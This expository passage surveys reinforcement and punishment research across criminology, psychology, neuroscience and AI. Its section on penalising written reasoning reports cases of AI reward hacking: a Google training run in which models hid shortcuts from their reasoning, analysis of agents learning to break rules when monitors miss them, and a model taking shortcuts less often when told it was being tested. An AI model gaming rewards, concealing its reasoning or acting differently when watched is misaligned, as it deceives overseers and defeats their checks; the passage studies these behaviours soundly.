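The result also depends on how an authority fines people. A French city later introduced fines for parents who collected their children late, and lateness fell significantly within a year. The city had involved parents in designing the scheme, explained the trouble that lateness caused, and could ultimately exclude a child. Parents are unlikely to mistake a fine for a price when it is introduced this way.

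### Certainty and severity

Criminologists study a broader version of this question, since no police force can watch everyone. Tyler (2025) compares the likelihood, speed and severity of punishment, and concludes from the research that likelihood matters most and severity least. Nagin (2013), in *Deterrence*, reports that studies of changes in police presence consistently find that it deters crime, whereas lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect. He specifies that the relevant likelihood is that of getting caught.

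In the simplest theory of rational crime, offenders weigh the probability of punishment times its severity, so doubling either should deter them equally. One reason it does not may be that people care less about the distant future. Suppose each year in prison counts 0.9 times as much as the year before. A ten-year sentence then weighs as much as 6.5 immediate years and a twenty-year sentence as much as 8.8, so doubling the sentence makes the threat only 35% worse, while doubling the chance of arrest makes it twice as bad. A review chapter titled *Deterrence* suggests another reason: arrest brings disgrace among friends and family, however long the sentence.

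If deterrence depends on the perceived chance of getting caught, it should weaken where that chance is low. In 1990 Lawrence Sherman reviewed 18 police crackdowns on offences such as drink-driving and drug dealing. Offending seemed to fall at first in 15 of them, but the effect often began to fade before the crackdown ended. In some cases the fall outlasted the crackdown, perhaps because people did not know that the extra police had gone.

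Prison offers a more direct comparison with the rats, because offenders leave the place of punishment and go home. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* cites a 2009 review which found that imprisonment has no effect on later offending or slightly increases it, compared with punishments outside prison. The reviewers thought this evidence was too weak to guide policy but strong enough to cast doubt on claims that prison teaches people a lasting lesson. Renewal could be part of the explanation, since many people return to the streets and friends they had before. But prisoners may also learn from other prisoners, and a criminal record makes it harder to find honest work. These explanations are hard to separate because no one can assign released prisoners to new surroundings as Bouton assigned his rats.

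### A penalty on written reasoning

With an AI system, engineers can see both what they penalised and what changed. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check how they reached a result. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training mistake at Google. Google meant to discourage reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend, for instance by passing a test without doing the task. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

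Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to mention its shortcuts less often.

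If signs of shortcuts are a good guide to their number, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, but the number taken openly fell from about 89 to 80, or 10%. The 61% fall is in a count of words, which a model can also write when it considers a shortcut and decides against it, or write several times about the same shortcut.

The basic policy-gradient update is enough to explain the change. Suppose an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.5 and a successful shortcut earns 1, but openly discussing the shortcut carries a penalty of 0.8. An openly discussed shortcut then earns 0.2, while an unmentioned one still earns 1. With a baseline of 0.5, the update makes openly discussed shortcuts less likely and unmentioned ones more likely, because the penalty applies only to the discussion.

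None of this requires the model to know about the penalty or intend to hide anything. A model that kept quiet because it believed the grader disliked such talk would be reward-seeking, but these figures would be the same whether or not that was the reason. Dragan and Popa use the episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar accidents at Anthropic.

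Penalising only actions would avoid this problem, but the grader would still have to notice them. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Training can favour breaking the rule whenever the gain exceeds the chance of detection times the penalty. If the gain is 1, the penalty is 12 and the monitor catches one violation in ten, the expected penalty is 1.2, so obeying yields more reward. If the monitor catches only one in twenty, the expected penalty drops to 0.6 and breaking the rule yields more. Baum argues that further training can itself lower the detection rate, because it also rewards the agent for violations the monitor misses. A harsher penalty would make obeying more rewarding again for a time, but it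 would also increase the advantage of going unnoticed.

### What the learner takes the punishment to mean

In all these cases, punishment may teach a learner when and where punishment occurs. This explanation fits the rats best. They stopped pressing in the room where pressing brought shocks and pressed again elsewhere. Comparing them with the rats whose shocks were unavoidable shows that they had learned about their own action as well as the place.

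Some language models have learned a similar distinction. In an experiment described in IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, harmful and harmless requests came in different styles, and the models learned to behave safely when a request looked like a test and unsafely when it did not. A released model may also make such a distinction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut 34% of the time, but 7% of the time when told in the first sentence of its instructions that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. These were quick tests, and they do not establish that a penalty in training caused the difference.

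The principle fits offenders only loosely, because people can learn about a punishment without experiencing it. A rat has to press the lever and get the shock, but a driver can read in a newspaper that a road has cameras and slow down without ever having paid a fine. If the newspaper is wrong, the driver slows down for cameras that do not exist. People are deterred by their beliefs about punishment, and they may believe it applies in far more places than it does, or in fewer.

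The principle fails for the parents in Haifa. They knew when and where the fine applied, but they came late more often while it was in force and continued to do so after it ended. To predict that, an observer would have needed to know what the parents would infer from the fine about the centre, or about what they owed the teacher.

In the Google run, the penalty depended on the words in the reasoning, and there was no second setting. Ending such a penalty would also have a different effect. A rat that has stopped pressing in room B can start again as soon as it is back in room A, because it has kept both lessons and the room determines which one it acts on. A language model may have no comparable cue that the penalty is over. If its developers correct the mistake but do not retrain the model, its parameters stay the same, and it will keep leaving shortcuts out of its reasoning as often as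 it did at the end of training.

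## Do reinforcement models from the laboratory predict everyday human behaviour?

Gneezy and Rustichini explained the Haifa parents' lateness only after observing it. Psychologists who use reinforcement learning models try to make predictions they can check. They write down a rule for how a person learns from each reward, fit it to a record of that person's choices, and test whether it accounts for the choices better than a simpler rule does. Most of this work uses short computer games, but a few researchers have applied the models to everyday activities such as playing sport and posting on social media.

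### Fitting a model to a basketball player

Neiman and Loewenstein (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in professional basketball players*, used a model simple enough to work through by hand. A player can shoot from close to the basket for two points or from further away for three. The model stores a value for each kind of shot, Q2 and Q3, which is roughly the number of points the player expects from it. After a three-point attempt, Q3 changes:

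new Q3 = Q3 + η × (R − Q3)

R is the number of points the attempt brought the team, and the bracket is the surprise, as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The learning rate, η, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the player ignores the result, and at 1 only the latest result counts. A second formula turns the values into a choice:

probability of a three = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q3 − Q2 + b)))

Here β determines how random the choices are. When β is 0, the values have no influence, and when it is high, even a small difference in value almost determines the choice. The last parameter, b, is a fixed preference for or against threes.

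Neiman and Loewenstein's median estimates were 0.47 for the learning rate on threes, 0.26 for β and −1.98 for b. A player with these settings who values a two at 1.2 points and a three at 1.3 would choose a three for the next shot with probability 0.38. If the player makes the three, the surprise is 1.7, Q3 rises to 2.1 and the probability of another three rises to 0.43. If the shot misses and the other team takes the ball, Q3 falls to 0.69 and the probability falls to 0.34.

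To fit the model, a computer runs this calculation with many combinations of settings and keeps the one that makes the player's actual sequence of shots most probable. Suppose the player does take another three after scoring. The model gives that choice a probability of 0.43 with a learning rate of 0.47 and 0.38 with a learning rate of 0, so the choice is slight evidence of learning, while a two would have been slight evidence against it. One shot provides little evidence, but the men in the sample averaged about 800 shots.

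Adding settings to a model never makes it fit past choices worse, so researchers penalise complexity. Under one common rule, the Akaike information criterion, an extra setting is worth adding only if it makes the observed choices more than 2.7 times as probable.

### After a successful three

Neiman and Loewenstein analysed more than 200,000 basketball shots by 291 men in the NBA and 15,000 by 41 women in the WNBA. After scoring a three-pointer, the men attempted another on their next shot 41% of the time, compared with 30% after missing one. For the women, the figures were 41% and 34%. For the NBA's most valuable player in 2007–08, they were 53% and 14%. The result of a two-point shot had almost no effect on whether players attempted a three-pointer next.

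This learning did not help. Players made 35.7% of their three-point shots after making one and 37.8% after missing one, and the team's points per attempt fell too. Accuracy may have dropped because defenders marked the scorer more closely, but the player still gained nothing by shooting more.

Defenders, coaches and teammates don't seem to explain the change in shot choice. Defenders who mark a scorer more closely should make another three-point attempt less likely, so they can't explain the increase. If coaches and teammates were giving the ball to whoever had just scored, players on the same team should have reacted to a similar degree, but they were no more alike than players on different teams. A player's sensitivity to the outcome of the last three-point attempt also correlated at 0.43 from one season to the next, about the same as shooting accuracy did.

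It is harder to rule out a belief in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just scored is more likely to score again, because the shot records are consistent with both this belief and the model. A player who shoots again because of the belief is drawing a conclusion about that day's form, whereas the model describes a change in a stored value.

The learning rule also does not specify what counts as repeating an action. According to *Spatial Generalization in Operant Learning*, the division into two-point and three-point shots dominates how basketball players generalise from one spot on the court to another. Grouping shots by distance alone would therefore put the boundaries in the wrong places.

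### Likes and the timing of posts

A rat with a single lever can choose only when to press it. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, treated posting pictures online in the same way, with likes as the reward. In their model, the net reward from a post is:

R − C/τ − R̄ × τ

R is the number of likes, and τ is the time since the last post. C is the effort of posting, which counts for more when posts come close together. R̄ is the average reward the user has come to expect, so the last term is the reward given up by waiting. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the best gap between posts, √(C/R̄). If C is 4 and R̄ is 1, with time in days, the user should post every two days. If R̄ rises to 4, the user should post every day. Like a policy-gradient agent, the simulated user tries slightly longer and shorter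 gaps and moves towards those that turn out better, rather than solving for the best gap directly.

Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to about 852,000 posts by 2,039 Instagram users and 191,000 by 2,127 members of forums on men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. It outperformed a model that assumed a constant average posting rate for about 70% of the Instagram users. The Instagram users waited about 18% less time, or roughly eight hours less, between posts when their estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. Forum members waited 8% to 18% less.

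A constant posting rate is a weak basis for comparison, although the model also did better than several others, including one based on how animals search for food. A more serious problem is that something else may raise both likes and posting. A gardener in June, for example, has more flowers to photograph, and other people may be keener to look at them. To test whether likes affect posting, Lindström and colleagues invited 176 people to post memes for 25 minutes and controlled how many likes they got. The average gap between posts was 10.9% longer when each post got 0 to 9 likes than when it got 10 to 19.

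The experiment makes it likely that likes affect posting, at least over 25 minutes. It does not distinguish a habit strengthened by likes from a deliberate attempt to get more of them, because either would make a user post faster when likes were plentiful. Lindström and colleagues accept that people also post for other reasons, such as expressing themselves or keeping up friendships. Their model predicts when someone will post but not what the post will contain.

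### Approval and moral outrage

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested whether Twitter users expressed more moral outrage after a day on which their outraged tweets had earned more likes and shares. They trained a program to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. They controlled for how much users tweeted, how many followers they had and how people responded to their other tweets.

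The effect was small. If feedback on a user's outrage doubled, the model predicted 2% to 3% more outrage on the user's next day of tweeting. Brady and colleagues point out that small effects can add up across a network, and that the feedback a politician receives may do much more than double. Unexpectedly high feedback predicted more outrage in both of their samples, as a model based on surprise implies, but unexpectedly low feedback predicted less outrage in only one.

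Users could also have learned by watching others. Those with more politically extreme networks expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, and responded less to likes. This might be because they had already seen what was normal in their network, or because angry people choose to follow extreme accounts. In two experiments with 120 people each, Brady and colleagues removed that choice by assigning participants to a simulated network. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from their network. Before getting any likes, those in a mostly outraged network chose an outraged tweet for their first post by odds of about five to one. In later rounds, they also learned from likes which tweets did well.

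Participants in the experiments were told to get as many likes as they could. The results therefore show that people can learn which posts win approval and pick up norms by watching others, but they don't show how strongly people pursue approval when nobody has asked them to.

### Learning rates that change with the task

Neiman and Loewenstein estimated model parameters from the behaviour they wanted to explain, as did Lindström and colleagues. A more impressive test would be to measure someone's learning rate in one situation and use it to predict what they do in another. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) tested whether this is possible by having 291 people aged 8 to 30 play three learning games in one session (*The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*).

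| Game | Feedback | Average learning rate after a reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match each butterfly to its favourite flower | Right choices usually rewarded, wrong ones sometimes | 0.22 |
| Find the box with the coin, which sometimes switches sides | Right choices usually rewarded, wrong ones never | 0.77 |
| Learn which of three buttons goes with each picture | Always accurate | 0.07 |

At a learning rate of 0.77, one reward moves an expectation 77% of the way from zero to its final level. At 0.07, the same change takes about 20 rewards. Average model settings differed more between games than individuals' settings did within a game.

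People who learned quickly in one game were only slightly more likely to learn quickly in another. Those whose learning rate was one standard deviation above average for their age in the butterfly game tended to be 0.13 standard deviations above average in the box game and 0.23 in the button game. There was no significant relationship between learning rates in the box and button games. The randomness of people's choices was slightly more consistent across games, with the strongest relationship at 0.28. Learning rates after unrewarded choices changed with age in opposite directions in the two games where they were measured. Noisy measurement does not fully explain these results, because simulated players with the same settings in every game showed clear relationships in all cases.

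One defence of the models is that learning rates ought to vary. A player should update quickly when the coin may have moved and slowly when the butterflies' preferences never change. The low learning rate in the button game probably also reflects its model, which attributed much of the fast learning to working memory, the small store of information that people can keep actively in mind. This variation is a good reason not to treat the learning rate as a personality trait. But a psychologist who wants to predict behaviour in an unfamiliar setting then also needs a theory of how the learning rate will adjust.

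The problem also affects medical research. *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, a meta-analysis, found that every model setting varied consistently from study to study, and cautions that a model fitted to one task is unlikely to simulate behaviour on another without further work. Context can even change whether people plan. In *Domain-specific contexts promote model-based decision making for basketball players*, Yang, Zhou and Sang (2026) gave players and novices the same decision problem twice, once with abstract symbols and once with tactical diagrams. The diagrams encouraged the players to plan.

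### Memory and habit in place of stored values

A model can fit the data well even when people learn in some other way. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) reanalysed seven data sets from 594 people who had played versions of the button game. They had to learn between two and six pictures at a time. Working memory can handle two or three pictures but fills up with six, so any slower learning from reward should then be easier to see.

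Each picture had one right button and two wrong ones. A person who stores values should become less likely to press a wrong button each time it fails, so when they make a mistake, they should tend to press the wrong button they have tried less often. Participants did this when there were few pictures. But in four of the five datasets that included sets of six pictures, their mistakes on those sets no longer depended on which wrong button had failed before. Late in learning, two groups even tended to repeat their more frequent mistake.

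Collins found that a combination of working memory and habit explained this best. The habit part strengthens whatever the person did, right or wrong. Suppose the stored strength of a button is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. After a wrong press, a value learner lowers the strength to 0.45, but the habit learner raises it to 0.55. The habit learner would never learn the right answers by itself. Working memory produces enough right answers early on for the habit learner to strengthen them, and the resulting behaviour looks much like learning from reward.

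In this account, people still respond to reward, but through memory. Losing the reward doesn't directly weaken a habit once it has formed, so the person has to remember to act differently. Such a habit alone can't explain the basketball results, because it would make another three-point attempt more likely after a miss as well as after a success. A player's memory of the last few shots could explain why misses and successes had different effects, and the effect of a three did fade within several shots.

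The button game makes remembering useful and gives clear feedback, so it may understate slower learning from reward. Collins got the same result in a version with unreliable feedback, but with only 34 people. She also notes that in earlier experiments, participants tested long after learning, when they could no longer rely on working memory, made choices consistent with the standard reinforcement account. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, raise a related doubt about whether a few running values can both summarise past rewards and drive choices. They replaced individual parts of a standard model with neural networks to test which of its assumptions are necessary.

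### What dopamine signals

Reinforcement models also owe their popularity to dopamine. In the standard account, a burst of dopamine reports a reward prediction error:

δ = R + V(next) − V(now)

R is the reward just received. One V term is the total reward the animal expects from the next moment onward, and the other is the total it expected from the present moment onward. This version omits the discount for simplicity. Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable time, always just before juice worth 1.

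| | Light comes on | Juice arrives | Juice fails to arrive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before learning | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After learning | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Neuroscientists had noticed this pattern in monkeys. In *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, Nasser, Calu and colleagues (2017) describe the usual interpretation, in which the burst passes the reward's value to the light, which then attracts the animal. The mice had pressed a lever for bursts of dopamine activity, which showed that the signal can reinforce behaviour as well as accompany it.

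In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that animals learn by looking back when a reward arrives and working out which events come before rewards more often than chance would predict. In their account, dopamine marks events that may be causes worth learning about. In one of their tests, mice got sugar water at random moments. The dopamine response to each drop grew as the mice got used to finding sugar there, which should not happen if dopamine signals surprise.

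The forward and backward figures can differ. Suppose a tone sounds ten times, a drop of sugar follows it five times, and there is no other sugar. The forward figure is 50%, because sugar follows half of the tones. The backward figure is 100%, because every drop came after a tone. If the experimenter adds five drops without a tone, the forward figure stays at 50%, but the backward figure falls to 50%.

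Defenders of the standard view have used such extra rewards to argue against the new theory. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weakened a learned cue more when they came without warning than when another cue announced them. If animals simply counted back from rewards to the cues that preceded them, both kinds of extra reward should weaken the cue equally. In response, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* proposes that animals may come to treat two cues for the same reward as equivalent, so that the second cue protects the first. This is plausible, since animals do generalise in this way, but it adds an assumption to rescue the theory. A fairer test would repeat the experiment with cues that the animals demonstrably treat as different.

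Timing poses a separate problem for the standard models. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart, in direct proportion to the interval. Mice would therefore learn as much in an hour from six rewards ten minutes apart as from sixty rewards one minute apart. A model with a fixed learning rate per trial predicts much more learning from the sixty. Its defenders could let the learning rate grow with the interval, but they would then have to explain why it grows, which the backward-looking theory already does.

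Dopamine also responds to prediction errors that don't involve reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in rats learning that one neutral cue followed another, and found that it tracked how wrong the rats' predictions were. This would help explain how Tolman's rats could learn a maze before they found food in it. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, artificial bursts of dopamine activity helped rats connect a cue with what came next but did not make the cue itself valuable.

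Another kind of prediction error concerns the animal's own movements. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues trained mice to go left or right for a reward depending on whether a sound was high or low. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, rose when the mice moved. The rise shrank as they learned which way they would go after each sound, and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced a familiar one. Rewards larger or smaller than usual made no significant difference to dopamine there.

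Greenstreet and colleagues call this an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal does and how strongly the situation predicted it. If a sound predicts a left turn with a strength of 0.2 and the mouse turns left, the error is 0.8. After many repetitions, the strength might be 0.9 and the error 0.1. When the experimenters triggered extra dopamine in this region as mice turned one way after a sound, the mice became more inclined to turn that way. This closely resembles Collins's habit, which strengthens an action regardless of its outcome, though Collins's result comes from people.

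The finding does not refute the standard account, because Greenstreet and colleagues also recorded signals that behaved like reward prediction errors in another part of the striatum. Their simulations showed that an animal can't learn to seek reward from action errors alone. They propose that reward errors first guide the animal to the right action, and action errors then make it routine. If people's brains work the same way, this would help explain why some habits persist after the rewards stop.

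### Goals people choose for themselves

In all these experiments, someone other than the learner decided what would count as a reward, whereas in everyday life people often decide for themselves what to attempt. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which 175 people played apprentice alchemists. On each turn, a player chose one of six potions and then two or four ingredients in order. The right sequence made the potion, and any other left an empty flask. Some recipes contained parts of others. After a short practice, players had 144 free turns, followed by a surprise test on every potion. They earned nothing extra for learning recipes.

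Molinaro and colleagues gave a text version to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. Each model played it 50 times.

People succeeded on 40% of their free turns and answered 64% of the test questions about the potions correctly. They typically worked out several recipes, one after another, and then practised them in rotation. GPT-5 and Qwen3 succeeded more often than people during the free turns but did worse on the test, because they tended to find one easy recipe and repeat it. Claude did poorly in both parts, though it improved when the task used acrobatic moves instead of potions. Gemini's choices were the most like people's, and it got nearly everything right on the test, but its runs differed from one another much less than people did. Even Centaur was a poor match for people. Asking the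 models to reason step by step or to act as student participants made them only a little more like people.

Molinaro and colleagues call the repetition by GPT-5 and Qwen3 reward hacking. That seems harsh, since players could choose any potion and nobody had told them to learn all six. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and newer models may choose differently. But the overall conclusion held when a version of GPT-5.4 played the original game on screen, and most of the models also differed from people in a separate experiment on choosing goals.

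In a potion-making game, a reinforcement model that counts only successful potions as rewards predicts GPT-5's behaviour better than most people's. Repeating a known recipe always works, while a random guess at a new one works one time in 12 with two ingredients and one time in 24 with four. Yet people kept passing up recipes they knew would work to try ones that would probably fail. The model could account for this if it also counted novelty or progress as a reward, as some AI researchers do when they build agents, but it would predict a player's choices only if the theorist set the size of that reward beforehand.

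## What do trained artificial agents pursue in unfamiliar environments?

Artificial agents offer a good test of how much a complete record of reward reveals about later behaviour. Engineers who train an agent from scratch know every reward it has received, whereas psychologists who model a person's choices know almost nothing about the rewards that person received before the experiment. Engineers can also put copies of the agent into as many new situations as they like.

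The best-known early case is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but used them to pursue something other than the coin.

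The rewards in training could not have prevented this. A reward of 10 for reaching the right-hand end would have produced the same numbers at the same moments as a reward of 10 for the coin. The training algorithm uses only those numbers, so from the same random starting point both rewards would have produced the same agent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a more general lemma that if a training environment is ambiguous between two goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

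The problem can be hard to see from a raw score alone. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent's small advantage may only reflect its skill at staying alive.

The agent may have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, where the coin used to be, rather than simply running to the right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept going right every time. The agent's network also produced an estimate of future reward for use in training. This estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to it. So the agent's reward estimates and its actions depended on different cues, and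 neither depended on the coin.

Some agents pursue more than one goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

### Rare exceptions in training

More varied training can solve the CoinRun problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin far more reliably when just 2% of training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level then found coins anywhere in a level. But designers have to know which cues to separate, and they may not know this in a less familiar task.

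The exceptions can also be too rare to matter in training. Suppose a mouse can earn a reward of at most 1 in each maze for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 999 mazes out of 1,000. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.999. If its trainers accept anything within 0.001 of the best possible average, they may accept this mouse. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this result. Their proof shows that a wrong goal can survive training, but it doesn't show that this is likely.

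Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training mazes by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. The corner-seeking mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it is elsewhere, so a program that selects mazes for high regret will keep moving the cheese out of the corner. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is nearly as low as possible will do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available mazes. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind produced the wrong goal less often than ordinary training did, but didn't eliminate it. The approach also requires designers who can build mazes that expose the wrong goal and reward the agent correctly in them.

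### Wrong goals and faulty rewards

The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent would have received it for getting the coin wherever the coin was. The agent scored badly on the same reward that had trained it. This differs from reward hacking, which a faulty reward can cause and in which the agent earns a high score.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses a reward function that rewards intermediate steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. In the paper's example, an agent moves through three states. It usually waits in an ordinary state with zero reward, then passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches the goal and returns to the ordinary state. If the wait averages 100 time steps and the goal's reward is 100, a full round averages 102 time steps and yields a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per time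 step.

Now suppose the designer replaces the penalty for being in the intermediate state with a reward of 5, because being there is a sign of progress. A full round earns 105, or about 1.03 a step, but an agent that stays in the intermediate state earns 5 a step. The best policy under this reward is to stay there for ever. By the designer's real standard, this policy loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible result.

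Developers can build this mistake into a reward without noticing. They often train a reward function on people's choices between short clips of behaviour. People tend to prefer a clip that ends in a promising position, but the usual algorithm treats their choices as judgments only of what was achieved within the clip, so it assigns reward to the promising position itself. Marklund and colleagues see this in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and other researchers with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

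An agent can also treat a means as an end when its reward is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained one to collect keys and open chests. Each chest used up a key, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Its behaviour resembles that of the agent on the ladder, but the remedy is to add training levels with spare keys rather than to improve the reward.

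### Colour, shape and luck

When several goals fit the training equally well, something other than the reward must determine which one the agent learns. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that colour guided its choice more than shape did.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze. Computer images represent yellow as a mixture of red and green, and an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either. In one experiment, 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting parameters and the training mazes. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many preferred the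 line and others preferred the gem. The green line was easy to find for agents that relied on green, but not for those that relied on red. The paper also reports that, in the original maze, shrinking the image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The apparent preference for colour may therefore have arisen partly because gems were visible more often.

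### One hundred and eight training histories

Brown and Young tested whether an agent's training history could predict its preferences. Each training maze contained an object that was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. They trained one agent to reach each of the 12 possible objects. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different one of the eight red or black objects. The main analysis covered 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

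In each test environment, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either, in 100 runs. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which brought the total to 24 objects. These made 276 pairs, and each pair had its own test environment.

The agents had learned to reach one object at a time, so nothing in their training required consistent choices between two. Yet a simple rule described most of their choices. It gives each object a score and predicts:

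probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If a red cross scores 1 more than a blue cross, the agent should choose it 73% of the time. If the blue cross scores 1 more than a black ring, the agent should choose the red cross over the ring 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict its favourite in the rest. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, excluding near-ties. That average covers 298 agents, including 190 extra agents whose training also included objects worth nothing. The result shows that the agents' preferences were consistent, but not that training history can predict them, because each agent's scores came from its own choices on other pairs.

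The scores revealed three patterns:

- Some features dominate. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross mattered most. An agent trained on a red cross pursued crosses more than red things, while one trained on a red diamond pursued red things more than diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, mattered least.
- Early goals persist. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds.
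- Old goals inhibit new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

In the last pattern, the agent resembles the rabbits that learned little about a light because a tone already predicted the puff of air. An agent that already pursues red things will find the red cross without learning much about crosses.

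### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young built this idea into a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's millions of parameters with ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, and simulates how training would change them:

1. Calculate a value for each colour and shape from the ten numbers, and add the values of an object's colour and shape to get its total value, v.
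2. Convert v into the probability, p, that the agent reaches the object: p = 1/(1 + e^−v).
3. Adjust the ten numbers in small steps to make the agent more likely to reach the training object.
4. If there is a second stage of training, start it with the numbers from the end of the first.
5. Use the values of the two objects in a test maze to predict how often the agent will reach each one, or neither.

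The size of each adjustment in step 3, when the maze contains only the goal, is proportional to:

(1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × salience

Salience works as it does in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, and the first bracket plays the role of surprise, so when one feature already has a high value, the others can gain less. τ allows for agents that don't pursue their goals perfectly, and learning stops when v reaches 1/τ. The middle factor affects the speed of learning but not where it stops.

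The fitted value of τ was about 0.70, so learning stops at a total of about 1.43. The fitted saliences imply relative learning rates of about 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 8.9 for cross. The full method also lets training on one feature raise or lower the value of another. Leaving that out and starting every value at zero gives these results:

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
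| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond only | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.95 |

All three patterns appear here. The cross gains more than red when the two start equal, the diamond keeps its value through the second stage, and prior training on red reduces the cross's gain from 0.95 to 0.41. The order of training also matters, as Brown and Young found for goals that share a feature.

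The agents in the first and third rows both finish training on the red cross and reach it equally often. When offered a blue cross and a red ring, assuming blue and ring have no value, the first should choose the cross about 62% of the time and the third should choose the ring about 65% of the time. The reward in the last stage alone would not predict this difference.

Brown and Young found the saliences by adjusting 57 numbers, shared by all the agents, until the simulated choices resembled the real ones. They then tested the method on training histories they had not used for fitting. The table shows how much the method reduced prediction error compared with treating all three outcomes (one object, the other, or neither) as equally likely.

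| Histories predicted | Full method | Ignoring the order of stages | Using only the last stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New histories of the same kinds | 58% | 58% | 44% |
| Two stages, after fitting to one | 51% | 47% | 30% |
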